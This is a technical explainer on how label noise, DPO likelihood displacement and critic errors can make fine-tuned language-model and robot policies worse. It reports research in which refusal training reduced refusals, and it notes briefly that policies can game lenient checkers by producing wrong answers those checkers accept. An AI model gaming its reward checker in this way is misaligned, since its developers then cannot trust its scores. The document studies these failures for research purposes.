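The proven radius is far too large to use directly. Because no Hellinger distance exceeds 1, a radius above 1 excludes nothing. In one of the paper's test environments, a grid of 16 squares with five actions and ten steps per episode, the formula gives a radius below 1 at 90% confidence only after about 1.8 million demonstrations. The experiments excluded many policies after 1,000 demonstrations or fewer, so they evidently used smaller radii than the theorem justifies. The theorem is informative about how fast the ball shrinks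 but does not give a practical radius.

The main guarantee concerns regret. In each round, regret is the gap between the best policy's score and the average score of the two policies being compared. Over T rounds, the total is at most of the order of

√T·√(log(1 + T/n)) + √T/√(n·γ_min),

leaving out constants and further logarithms. For a fixed number of rounds, this goes to zero as the demonstrations increase. The reason is that any two policies inside a small ball behave alike, so comparing them can't cost much.

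The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of trajectory features that the algorithm already knows, and the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The demonstrator must also be the best policy available, so with unlimited demonstrations, cloning alone would find that policy and the comparisons would add nothing. The theorem does not cover the case where the demonstrator can be improved on, which is when developers most need feedback.

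The researchers tested BRIDGE on a simulated two-jointed arm with 20 demonstrations, varying the radius of the ball. With a very large ball, BRIDGE did little better than preference learning without demonstrations. Shrinking the ball reduced regret until it excluded the best candidates, which no number of comparisons could then recover. The researchers made the candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the cloned policy's parameters, and they computed the preferences from the true reward. BRIDGE was therefore choosing among ready-made policies, which is easier than training a new one.

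Mistakes in the demonstrations undermined the method. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies that remained inside the ball on the 16-square grid when some of the demonstrated actions were random.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

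Increasing the demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 cut the remaining candidates by more than two thirds when the data was clean, but made no difference when 10% or 20% of the actions were random.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the policy never falls below its starting point, because regret adds up the gaps from the best policy, not from the starting one. Suppose the cloned policy scores 0.9 and the best policy scores 1. Keeping the clone for 1,000 rounds gives a total regret of 100. An algorithm that scores zero for 50 rounds and then finds the best policy has a regret of only 50. BRIDGE even selects policies whose quality is uncertain, because comparing them provides the most information.

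### What random flips cost

Suppose that people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that a share ε of the labels are then flipped at random. A label favours A if it was for A and stayed, or was for B and flipped:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Flipping shrinks A's lead over an even split from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows as the inverse square of that lead. For comparisons that are close to even, where flipping barely changes the variance of a label, the flipped dataset must be about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large.

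The last column below applies this to a response that people prefer 60% of the time. It gives the number of labels needed to detect the preference with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Labels flipped | Lead over 50% | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 1 | about 200 |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 | about 310 |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 | about 550 |
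| 30% | 4 points | 6.25 | about 1,200 |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 | about 4,900 |
| 45% | 1 point | 100 | about 20,000 |

If the threshold of 2,000 comparisons scaled the same way, a reward model would need about 5,600 comparisons to get started with 20% of the labels flipped, and 12,500 with 30% flipped.

Flipped labels also shrink the reward differences that the reward model learns. A response that is three units better should win 95% of comparisons. With 20% of labels flipped, it wins 77%, and a reward model fitted to those labels gives it a lead of only 1.2 units. At the same β, the policy then moves less, much as it would with clean labels and a heavier KL penalty. If labellers compare all pairs of responses equally often, uniform flips below 50% don't change the ranking by win rate. With unlimited labels, the reward model would still rank every response correctly, and the optimal penalised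 policy would be no worse than the starting point. In this idealised case, random flips therefore do harm only when there are too few labels.

Mistakes that depend on content behave differently. Suppose again that people truly prefer A 60% of the time, but A is short and B is long, and labellers have a weakness for length. They wrongly switch 30% of the labels that should favour A and only 10% of those that should favour B. A then wins

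0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46

of the comparisons, and B looks better. Only 22% of the labels are wrong. If the same 22% had been spread at random, A would still have won, with 55.6%.

More labels can't correct this bias. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points, so 46% is compatible with either answer. With 10,000, it is half a point, which puts 46% clearly below half, and the reward model favors the wrong answer with high confidence. The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus a sampling term that falls as 1/n, and more labels reduce only the sampling term. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the feedback is good enough.

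### Noisy preferences in language models

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google measured the effect of the error rate directly. They treated the choices of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, then corrupted them in three ways: flipping them at random, making mistakes more likely between responses of similar quality, or adding Gaussian noise to each score. They used DPO to fine-tune a supervised model of 770 million parameters on summaries and helpful dialogue, and counted how often the result beat the supervised model.

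Up to about 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the fine-tuned model still won more than half of its comparisons with the imitation starting point, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won fewer than half.

The flip formula helps explain why the losses accelerate. In close comparisons, 10,000 labels with 10% flipped are worth about 6,400 clean ones. With 30% flipped they are worth 1,600, with 40% they are worth 400, and with 45% only 100. Losing some labels hardly matters while there are plenty. The result at 50% shows that too little information can do harm. Those labels carried none, but training on them with DPO still changed the policy and made a competent model worse.

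Real datasets are in the range where this matters. The paper collects estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices and 15% to 42% of AI judges' choices disagree with the reference judgement. Those rates probably include systematic mistakes, which the experiment left out. The three kinds of noise did similar damage at equal rates, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters more than the type, but none of the three favoured a particular feature such as length. The flawed judge in Ye and colleagues' study, a small model with consistent weaknesses, is closer to that kind of bias, and its choices lowered accuracy when β was small.

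Increasing β did not protect the policy from noise and sometimes lowered the win rate. Discarding uncertain pairs worked better. When mistakes were concentrated in close comparisons, keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence improved results at every noise rate, although it removed more than half the data. It did not help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made results worse. The test overstated how well filtering would work in practice, because the confidence came from the gold reward model. A developer would have to estimate it with a model trained on the noisy labels.

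### Flipped labels in robot training

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) tested a method for robots that was designed to withstand wrong labels. They used diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The preferences concerned how the robot did a task. In one task, for example, the robot had to reach a finish line, and the preferred trajectories passed the obstacles on the left.

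DPO trains the policy to satisfy every preference pair, including those with wrong labels. RoDiF requires it to satisfy only a chosen share of them. If that share is 70%, the policy can ignore the 30% of pairs that fit worst, which will ideally be the ones with flipped labels. With clean labels, ordinary DPO steered the robot towards the preferred way of doing the task about as well as RoDiF. As the researchers flipped more labels, DPO became less effective, while RoDiF held up better. They compared the two methods only on how the robot did the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO lowered the success rate.

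Success rates are available for RoDiF on all five tasks and for three variants of DPO on obstacle avoidance. CPO adds an imitation term, IPO is meant to reduce overfitting to the labels, and SimPO requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected behaviour without using a reference policy.

| Task and method | Starting policy | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
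| Avoiding obstacles, RoDiF | 78% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Avoiding obstacles, CPO | 78% | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Avoiding obstacles, IPO | 78% | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| Avoiding obstacles, SimPO | 78% | 43% | 10% | 27% |
| Pushing blocks, RoDiF | 58% | 53% | 56% | 54% |
| Sorting blocks, RoDiF | 82% | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Aligning a box, RoDiF | 5% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Stacking blocks, RoDiF | 23% | 29% | 25% | 27% |

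With 100 trials per policy on obstacle avoidance, the margin of error for a difference from the imitation starting point is roughly ±10 to 13 points. SimPO's losses and IPO's largest loss are far outside that margin. But SimPO lost 35 points even with clean labels, so wrong labels can't be the main cause of its losses. Both methods also did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. RoDiF's gains on this task and its small losses on block pushing are within or close to the margin.

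Two features of the test made the flipped labels easier to withstand. First, on the obstacle and pushing tasks, the researchers adjusted the share of votes RoDiF could ignore to suit the known corruption rate, which a developer would have to guess. Second, they matched each of 20 preferred trajectories with each of 20 rejected ones, then flipped labels individually among the resulting 400 pairs. Each trajectory appeared in 20 pairs, so with 30% of pairs flipped, only about 2% of trajectories would have wrong labels in most of their pairs. A person who misjudged a trajectory would probably mislabel many of its pairs, and those mistakes would not cancel out.

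The pairing also explains how so few trajectories could be enough. All 400 labels concerned one choice, whether to pass on the left or the right, whereas a reward model for general instructions has to learn what makes thousands of different answers good. When Vatsa and colleagues flipped more than half of the labels, the robot learned to pass on the side that the original labels rejected, as the formula predicts, because 1 − 2ε is then negative.

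### Wrong marks on checkable answers

Some training rewards come from a checker, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for a program. Suppose it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A policy that is right with probability s then earns an average reward of

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s.

If a and b are constant and add up to less than 1, a higher success rate always earns a higher average reward. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an improvement from 50% to 60% correct raises the average reward by 7 points instead of 10. Training should therefore work despite a fair number of random marking errors, though more slowly. These errors can also be averaged out easily, because the policy keeps producing new answers for the checker to mark.

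Random errors are most disruptive on hard questions. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, an accurate checker gives the policy nothing to learn from. But a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers has a 57% chance of accepting at least one in a group of eight, and GRPO then reinforces that wrong answer. Over many groups these updates cancel, but they add noise to training.

A checker with a fixed answer key repeats the same errors every time, and their effect depends on the type of question. If the key gives the wrong number for an open-ended math problem, the policy will rarely produce that same number, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the policy learns little from the question. If the key to a yes-or-no question is wrong, the checker rewards the wrong answer every time the policy gives it. The same share of wrong keys can therefore be almost harmless in one dataset and equivalent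 to flipped preferences in another.

The formula is reassuring only if *a* stays fixed. A policy can raise its reward by getting more answers right, or by writing wrong answers that the checker is more likely to accept. Wen and colleagues' two-test programming reward and the lenient rubric judges both made the second possible. A checker's error rate can therefore rise during training, as a learned reward model's can.

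### Fewer labels or cleaner ones

Filtering labels leaves fewer of them but makes them more accurate, and Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. They began with robot policies that succeeded about 40% of the time on five RoboMimic tasks and let each policy make 500 further attempts. A program estimated how much progress the robot had made by comparing camera images from these attempts with images from demonstrations. For each pair of segments, the program labelled the one with more progress as preferred, without human input, and discarded the pair if the two estimates differed by less than a threshold.

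Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate and left fewer of them. Policies did best at a moderate threshold of 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were almost perfect, but there were so few that success fell sharply from its peak.

The flip formula gives a rough way to weigh the number of labels against their accuracy. If N labels remain after filtering and a share ε of them are wrong, they are worth about N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. For example, 10,000 pairs with 30% wrong are worth about 1,600 clean pairs. A filter that keeps 4,000 pairs with 10% wrong raises that to 2,560, while one that keeps only 300 with 1% wrong lowers it to 288. These figures are illustrative and calculated as if the mistakes were random. A strict filter also removes close comparisons, which may be the ones that teach fine distinctions.

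Systematic mistakes did more damage in the same study. Luu and colleagues kept the rest of the training pipeline and changed the source of the labels, with these success rates:

| Source of the labels | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no preferences | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Temporal OT, another image-matching score | 20.7% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Cumulative progress, summed over the segment | 32.0% | 70.7% | 42.0% |
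| CLIP, similarity to the task description | 36.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Robometer, a pretrained progress model | 38.7% | 85.3% | 40.0% |
| Progress made within the segment | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |

On the lifting task, all but the last source left the policy worse than it started. With 150 trials per policy, the margin is about ±11 points, so the first two losses are probably real and the other two may be chance. The cumulative score is consistently wrong in one direction. It adds up, over a segment, the progress made since the start of the attempt, and because that progress never goes down, segments from late in the task score higher. A robot that does nothing near the end can outscore one that has just picked up the cube. The researchers corrected this by subtracting the progress at the start of the segment from the progress at its end, and this change alone raised success from 32.0% to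 96.7%.

The number of attempts mattered much less. With 125 attempts instead of 500, the corrected method still reached 92.3% on lifting and 65.7% on fitting the nut.

It also worked with little data on a large pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter VLA, on ten longer tasks with five demonstrations and 20 attempts for each. Those 250 trajectories produced 47,878 preference pairs. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for further imitation of the demonstrations and the successful attempts. On one task where none of the 20 attempts had succeeded, both methods stayed below 4%. The comparisons could rank the failures but contained no successful attempt for the policy to learn from.

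## Do methods without a separate reward model avoid the problem?

DPO and similar methods don't avoid the problem. They build the reward model into the policy, so mistakes in what the policy learns from the labels still affect its behaviour. They can also fail in their own way, when training makes the preferred response less likely and moves its probability to responses that nobody compared. Drawing new pairs from the policy during training should reduce that second failure, but it doesn't help if the judge labelling the pairs is bad.

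### What the DPO loss constrains

DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal penalised policy to give the reward, then puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normaliser Z(x), a sum over every possible response that nobody can compute, cancels. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β·Δ), where Δ = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

At the start the policy equals the reference, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

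Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implied reward β·log(π/π_ref) can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore represent wrong reward functions as well as correct ones.

For a given pair, the loss depends on the policy only through Δ, the gap between two log-ratios, and not on the probability of the preferred response itself. If both responses become ten times less likely, Δ and the loss stay the same.

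### How both responses can become less likely

Suppose a model should disagree with a statement and has three possible replies: No, Never and Yes. The only labelled pair has No as the preferred reply and Never as the rejected one, and β is 0.5.

| Policy | No | Never | Yes | Δ | DPO loss | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Intended result | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 1.39 | 0.405 | 0.16 |
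| Displaced, early | 0.455 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.69 | 0.535 | 0.28 |
| Displaced, middle | 0.227 | 0.045 | 0.727 | 1.39 | 0.405 | 1.17 |
| Displaced, late | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.921 | 2.08 | 0.303 | 1.88 |

In the displaced rows, the loss falls at every stage because Never loses probability faster than No does. The lost probability goes to Yes, which nobody labelled, so a policy that disagreed 90% of the time ends up agreeing 92% of the time. The middle displaced policy has exactly the same loss as the intended one, although its KL divergence from the starting policy is seven times as large.

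If each reply had its own parameter, training would raise the score of No, lower that of Never and leave that of Yes unchanged, so No would become more likely. But in a language model the replies share parameters. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each candidate for the next token by the inner product of this vector and the token's output vector. Suppose the output vectors lie on a line, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. To favour No over Never, training moves the hidden vector in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is towards Yes. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the score of Yes, subtracts 1 from that of No and subtracts 2 from that of Never. The displaced rows follow from movements of log 2, log 4 and log 8.

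*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and proves a general version of the geometric argument. Its smallest experiment trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word.

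### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in a set of unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the better one.

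After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. Both models ended below their starting policies, but those policies were already moderately aligned and were not the products of imitation alone.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair resembled "No" against "Never". Picking the winner at random gave similar results, so errors in ranking the two refusals were not the main cause. Training separately on pairs of two unsafe answers did the same damage.

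To find the harmful pairs, the researchers derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ − ‖s⁺‖².

Here s⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the preferred response, and s⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is zero if the two sums are identical, −‖s⁺‖² if they are at right angles, and positive if s⁻ points the same way as s⁺ but is longer.

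This was tested on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, was not a useful predictor of these changes.

On the refusal data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more, so the method requires discarding at least 85% of the data. Adding an imitation term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less.

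A fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a sign of damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain that the reference policy is often trained to imitate the preferred responses. If the imitation is good, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses is about −KL(π_ref‖π). This value is zero when training starts and negative for any other policy, so the average has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, the quality of the summaries first rose as this average fell, and declined only later.

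### Why β is a weak restraint on finite data

If people prefer y_w in a share p of comparisons, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest at

Δ = (1/β) · log[p/(1 − p)].

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the target for Δ is 2.77, which multiplies the odds of y_w against y_l by 16. If the label is always the same, p is 1 and the target is infinite for every β. The slope of the loss, −β·σ(−β·Δ), shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so each further step increases Δ.

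Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and pointed out that small samples make it common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and when a pair has only one label, the labelling is always unanimous.

With unanimous labels, β affects how quickly the gap Δ grows but does not limit it. For the policy to predict such a label with 95% confidence, β·Δ has to reach 2.94. Reaching that value multiplies the odds by 19 at β = 1 and by about 6 trillion at β = 0.1. Developers therefore have to limit the drift in some other way, such as stopping early.

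A separate reward model fitted to the same labels would also have an infinite optimal gap. In practice, regularisation keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty is weighed against a finite reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting of the reward model makes two-stage RLHF more robust than DPO.

Their own reply is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target:

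loss = (Δ − 1/(2τ))².

In IPO, the constant τ plays the role of DPO's β, and going past the target raises the loss. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one is always preferred, DPO drives the probability of the preferred response to 1 for any β, while IPO stops at σ(1/(2τ)). This is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1.

IPO's target still applies only to Δ. With τ = 0.36, the intended policy and the middle displaced policy in the table above both have an IPO loss of about zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm* gives a similar example where one of three responses never appears in the data and infinitely many policies are optimal. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both IPO and DPO.

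A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss while still ranking a pair in the wrong order if the reference policy favoured the rejected response strongly enough. With τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by 148, so a rejected response that was 400 times as likely as the preferred one remains 2.7 times as likely. Another proposal replaces the KL divergence with a χ² divergence, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting algorithm as provably robust to overoptimisation.

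### The same rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew.

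The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the form they found for best-of-n sampling, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well. The two curves return to the starting score at different KL divergences, so the fits confirm that quality peaks and then declines, but they don't reliably show where a policy would become worse than its starting point.

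With weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. They had not yet trained on any example twice, so memorising repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

Policy size mattered more than it had with a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is probably because a larger DPO policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

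Length was one possible cause of the decline, because DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for longer answers in the data. The researchers added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Length is therefore only one of the features that these methods can exploit.

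For a given model size, neither the loss nor how accurately the policy's implied reward ranked pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who watches only these ordinary training measurements could miss both the peak and the decline.

### Fixed pairs and pairs from the current policy

The DPO loss can use pairs collected before training or pairs sampled from the policy during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on four tasks, using the IPO loss for both. The researchers treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and used it to relabel an existing set of pairs. One group of policies trained directly on those pairs. For the other group, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses from the current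 policy. Neither group received more labels from the true judge.

Fresh pairs generally gave better results at the same KL divergence and a higher peak on every task. But both groups eventually got worse with further optimisation.

More varied data did not explain the advantage. The researchers saved all the fresh pairs from a run, shuffled them and trained another policy on them. On most tasks this was little better than training on the original fixed pairs, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Training on pairs written by a strong, fully trained policy left the new policy only slightly above the supervised start. Fixed pairs were more useful when at least one response came from the starting policy. So a policy seems to learn most from a pair that contains a response it would currently produce. In the DPO runs on OpenVLA, by contrast, the rejected actions were artificial noise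 rather than the robot's own mistakes.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the pairs were renewed. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics, using an answer checker, and for chat, using a reward model. The fixed pairs came from the starting model. In the table, MATH500 scores are the percentage of correct answers, and GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

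| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new pairs from an updated model every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new pairs from the current model at every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fixed pairs improved the model on all three tests, so they don't necessarily make a policy worse. Fresh pairs improved it more, and the policy that generated them didn't have to be fully up to date. In mathematics, updating that policy every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step. On chat, updating it every 100 steps was too unstable.

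A theoretical result explains why fresh pairs might need fewer labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, R the largest possible distance from the start to the target policy, and C a measure of how poorly the starting policy samples the responses needed to identify that target. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of labels is

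- with fixed pairs: at least C/ε²
- with fresh pairs: the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε)

For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels with fixed pairs and about 3,900 with fresh ones. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, and the improved policy then produces more informative pairs for the next batch. This works only if the labeller is exact and each batch is at least on the order of C in size.

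Fresh pairs also have practical drawbacks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that they require frequent access to a judge during training. As a compromise, it suggests generating one batch from the policy beforehand and mixing it with existing data. Tang et al. and Lanchantin et al. used learned models to label open-ended responses, which brings back the separate reward model that DPO was meant to remove. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on the policy's own responses can destabilise training and sharply reduce performance.

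### Failures that fresh pairs can and cannot correct

Fresh pairs should limit likelihood displacement because they add the third response to the comparisons. In the example with No, Never and Yes, about 60% of pairs drawn from the early displaced policy would contain a Yes. A competent judge would prefer No or Never to Yes, so training would make Yes less likely again. Razin and colleagues also sampled their pairs from the models themselves, but only before training, so the pairs did not include the unsafe answers that later became common. Repeating the refusal experiment with new pairs sampled at regular intervals would test this explanation.

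Fresh sampling also weakens the effect of unanimous labels. Once a rejected response becomes rare, it seldom appears in new pairs, so training stops pushing its probability towards zero.

Mistakes in the labels remain a problem even when training uses fresh pairs. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses generally grew longer during training on fresh pairs. To account for this, the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep. Tang and colleagues' preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data that model was trained on, which may partly explain the later decline. Ye and colleagues' DPO runs still lost accuracy with a flawed judge and a small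 β, even though they drew new pairs every round.

Fresh pairs also don't prevent the loss of abilities that the labels don't cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, with new pairs at every step, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, well outside the margin of error of about ±4 points. A model that had first reached 58.7% through mathematics training dropped to 33.3% after chat training. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided the loss, and that model scored 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

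## How can fine-tuning do damage when the reward is correct?

Training on a correct reward can still leave a policy worse, because training can go wrong before it reaches the best policy for that reward. The algorithm relies on its own estimates of which actions are good, and these can be wrong. Its updates also change the parameters that store the policy's existing skills. Bad estimates mostly cause temporary dips in performance, because further experience corrects them, but a skill that the policy stops using during training may never come back.

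### An untested value estimate

Most of the robot algorithms below learn a value function, or critic. It gives an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that the policy will collect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Each update moves the estimate towards

reward received + γ · (estimated value of the next state),

where γ is a discount at or just below 1. The second term is itself an estimate, so an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

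Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has two states. Some invented numbers make it concrete. In state s₀, action a₀ is correct and ends the episode with a reward of 10. Action a₁ leads to state s₁ with no reward, and from there the policy can earn only 2. The recorded data contain no visit to s₁, so the estimate there is still whatever the untrained network happened to produce, say 30. The policy correctly chooses a₀ until a single exploratory step takes it to s₁. If γ is 1 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, this follows:

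| Episode | Action in s₀ | Reward | Q(s₀, a₁) afterwards | Q(s₁, a₁) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 4 | 30 |
| 1 | a₁, by exploration | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | a₁ | 2 | 16.5 | 9 |
| 3 | a₁ | 2 | 12.75 | 5.5 |
| 4 | a₁ | 2 | 9.1 | 3.75 |
| 5 | a₀ | 10 | 9.1 | 3.75 |

The exploratory step causes one bad episode, and the false estimate causes three more. The policy then returns to the right action, so the drop in performance is temporary. The drop can be larger in a neural network, because the same parameters produce the estimates for many states.

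Wang and colleagues found such dips in simulated walking and running robots. They trained their starting policies on D4RL recordings with InAC, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm that considers only actions found in the data. Unlike a purely cloned policy, these policies came with a critic. They then fine-tuned the policies using the true reward from the simulator.

The baseline for fine-tuning was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values while keeping some randomness. Three other methods add safeguards. PEX keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy and chooses between its actions and those of a new policy, PROTO adds a KL penalty, and the third trains ten critics together. Every method made near-optimal starting policies worse in at least one of two environments, averaged over 15 runs.

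Better starting policies tended to fall further, most clearly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. In the other two environments, policies of every quality fell to near-random performance before recovering. Part of this pattern arises because a better policy has further to fall before it reaches the same low level. The returns also come from episodes in which the robot was exploring, so some of the measured drop reflects deliberately random actions.

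To look for the cause, the researchers examined the policies after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, when performance had usually dropped. SAC had shifted the policy towards actions that the original critic rated highly but the starting policy avoided. Those actions were probably missing from the recordings, so their estimated values were untested.

SAC recovered from its dips and eventually outperformed the same algorithm trained from scratch. When the algorithm always used the lowest of ten critics' estimates, performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d soon dropped and had not returned to its initial level after 700,000 steps. The estimates it used were much too pessimistic. With two critics, performance also fell steeply at first, but the policy then learned faster and ended up better than with ten.

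Some dips may be hard to avoid even with good estimates, because a straight path between two good policies can pass through bad ones. Wang and colleagues blended a near-optimal starting policy with the final policy that SAC had reached from it. At 70% starting policy and 30% final policy, performance was close to random, though both policies were good.

### Cautious methods and Automatic Jump-Start

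One remedy is to keep using the conservative algorithm that produced the starting policy during fine-tuning. InAC and AWAC largely avoided the dip this way, and IQL did so less reliably. But they learned slowly, and SAC ended far ahead of them in a couple of environments. Slow learning loses much of the benefit of fine-tuning a mediocre policy, though it matters little if the policy is already near its best.

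Wang and colleagues tried to combine the two with Automatic Jump-Start. It builds on an earlier method, Jump-Start, in which the starting policy controls the first part of each episode and a learning policy takes over for the rest. A mistake near the end of an episode has little time to lead the robot into unfamiliar states, so the learning policy begins with the last steps and works backwards. The automatic version runs as follows:

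1. A guide policy, trained with InAC, controls the first h steps. At first, h covers the whole episode.
2. An exploration policy, which begins as a copy of the guide and learns by SAC, controls the remaining steps.
3. After each episode, a separate value function estimates from the collected data how well this combination would perform.
4. If the estimate is at least as high as the one for the starting policy, the algorithm reduces h by a fixed amount.

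In the original Jump-Start, the developer has to set how far performance may slip before the learning policy gets more control. The best setting differed between strong and weak starts, and finding it takes trial runs that a hospital or factory can't risk. The automatic version needs no such setting. Over nine combinations of robot and dataset, with 15 runs each, its final improvement was similar to SAC's, and its worst drop in performance was much smaller than SAC's and only slightly larger than InAC's.

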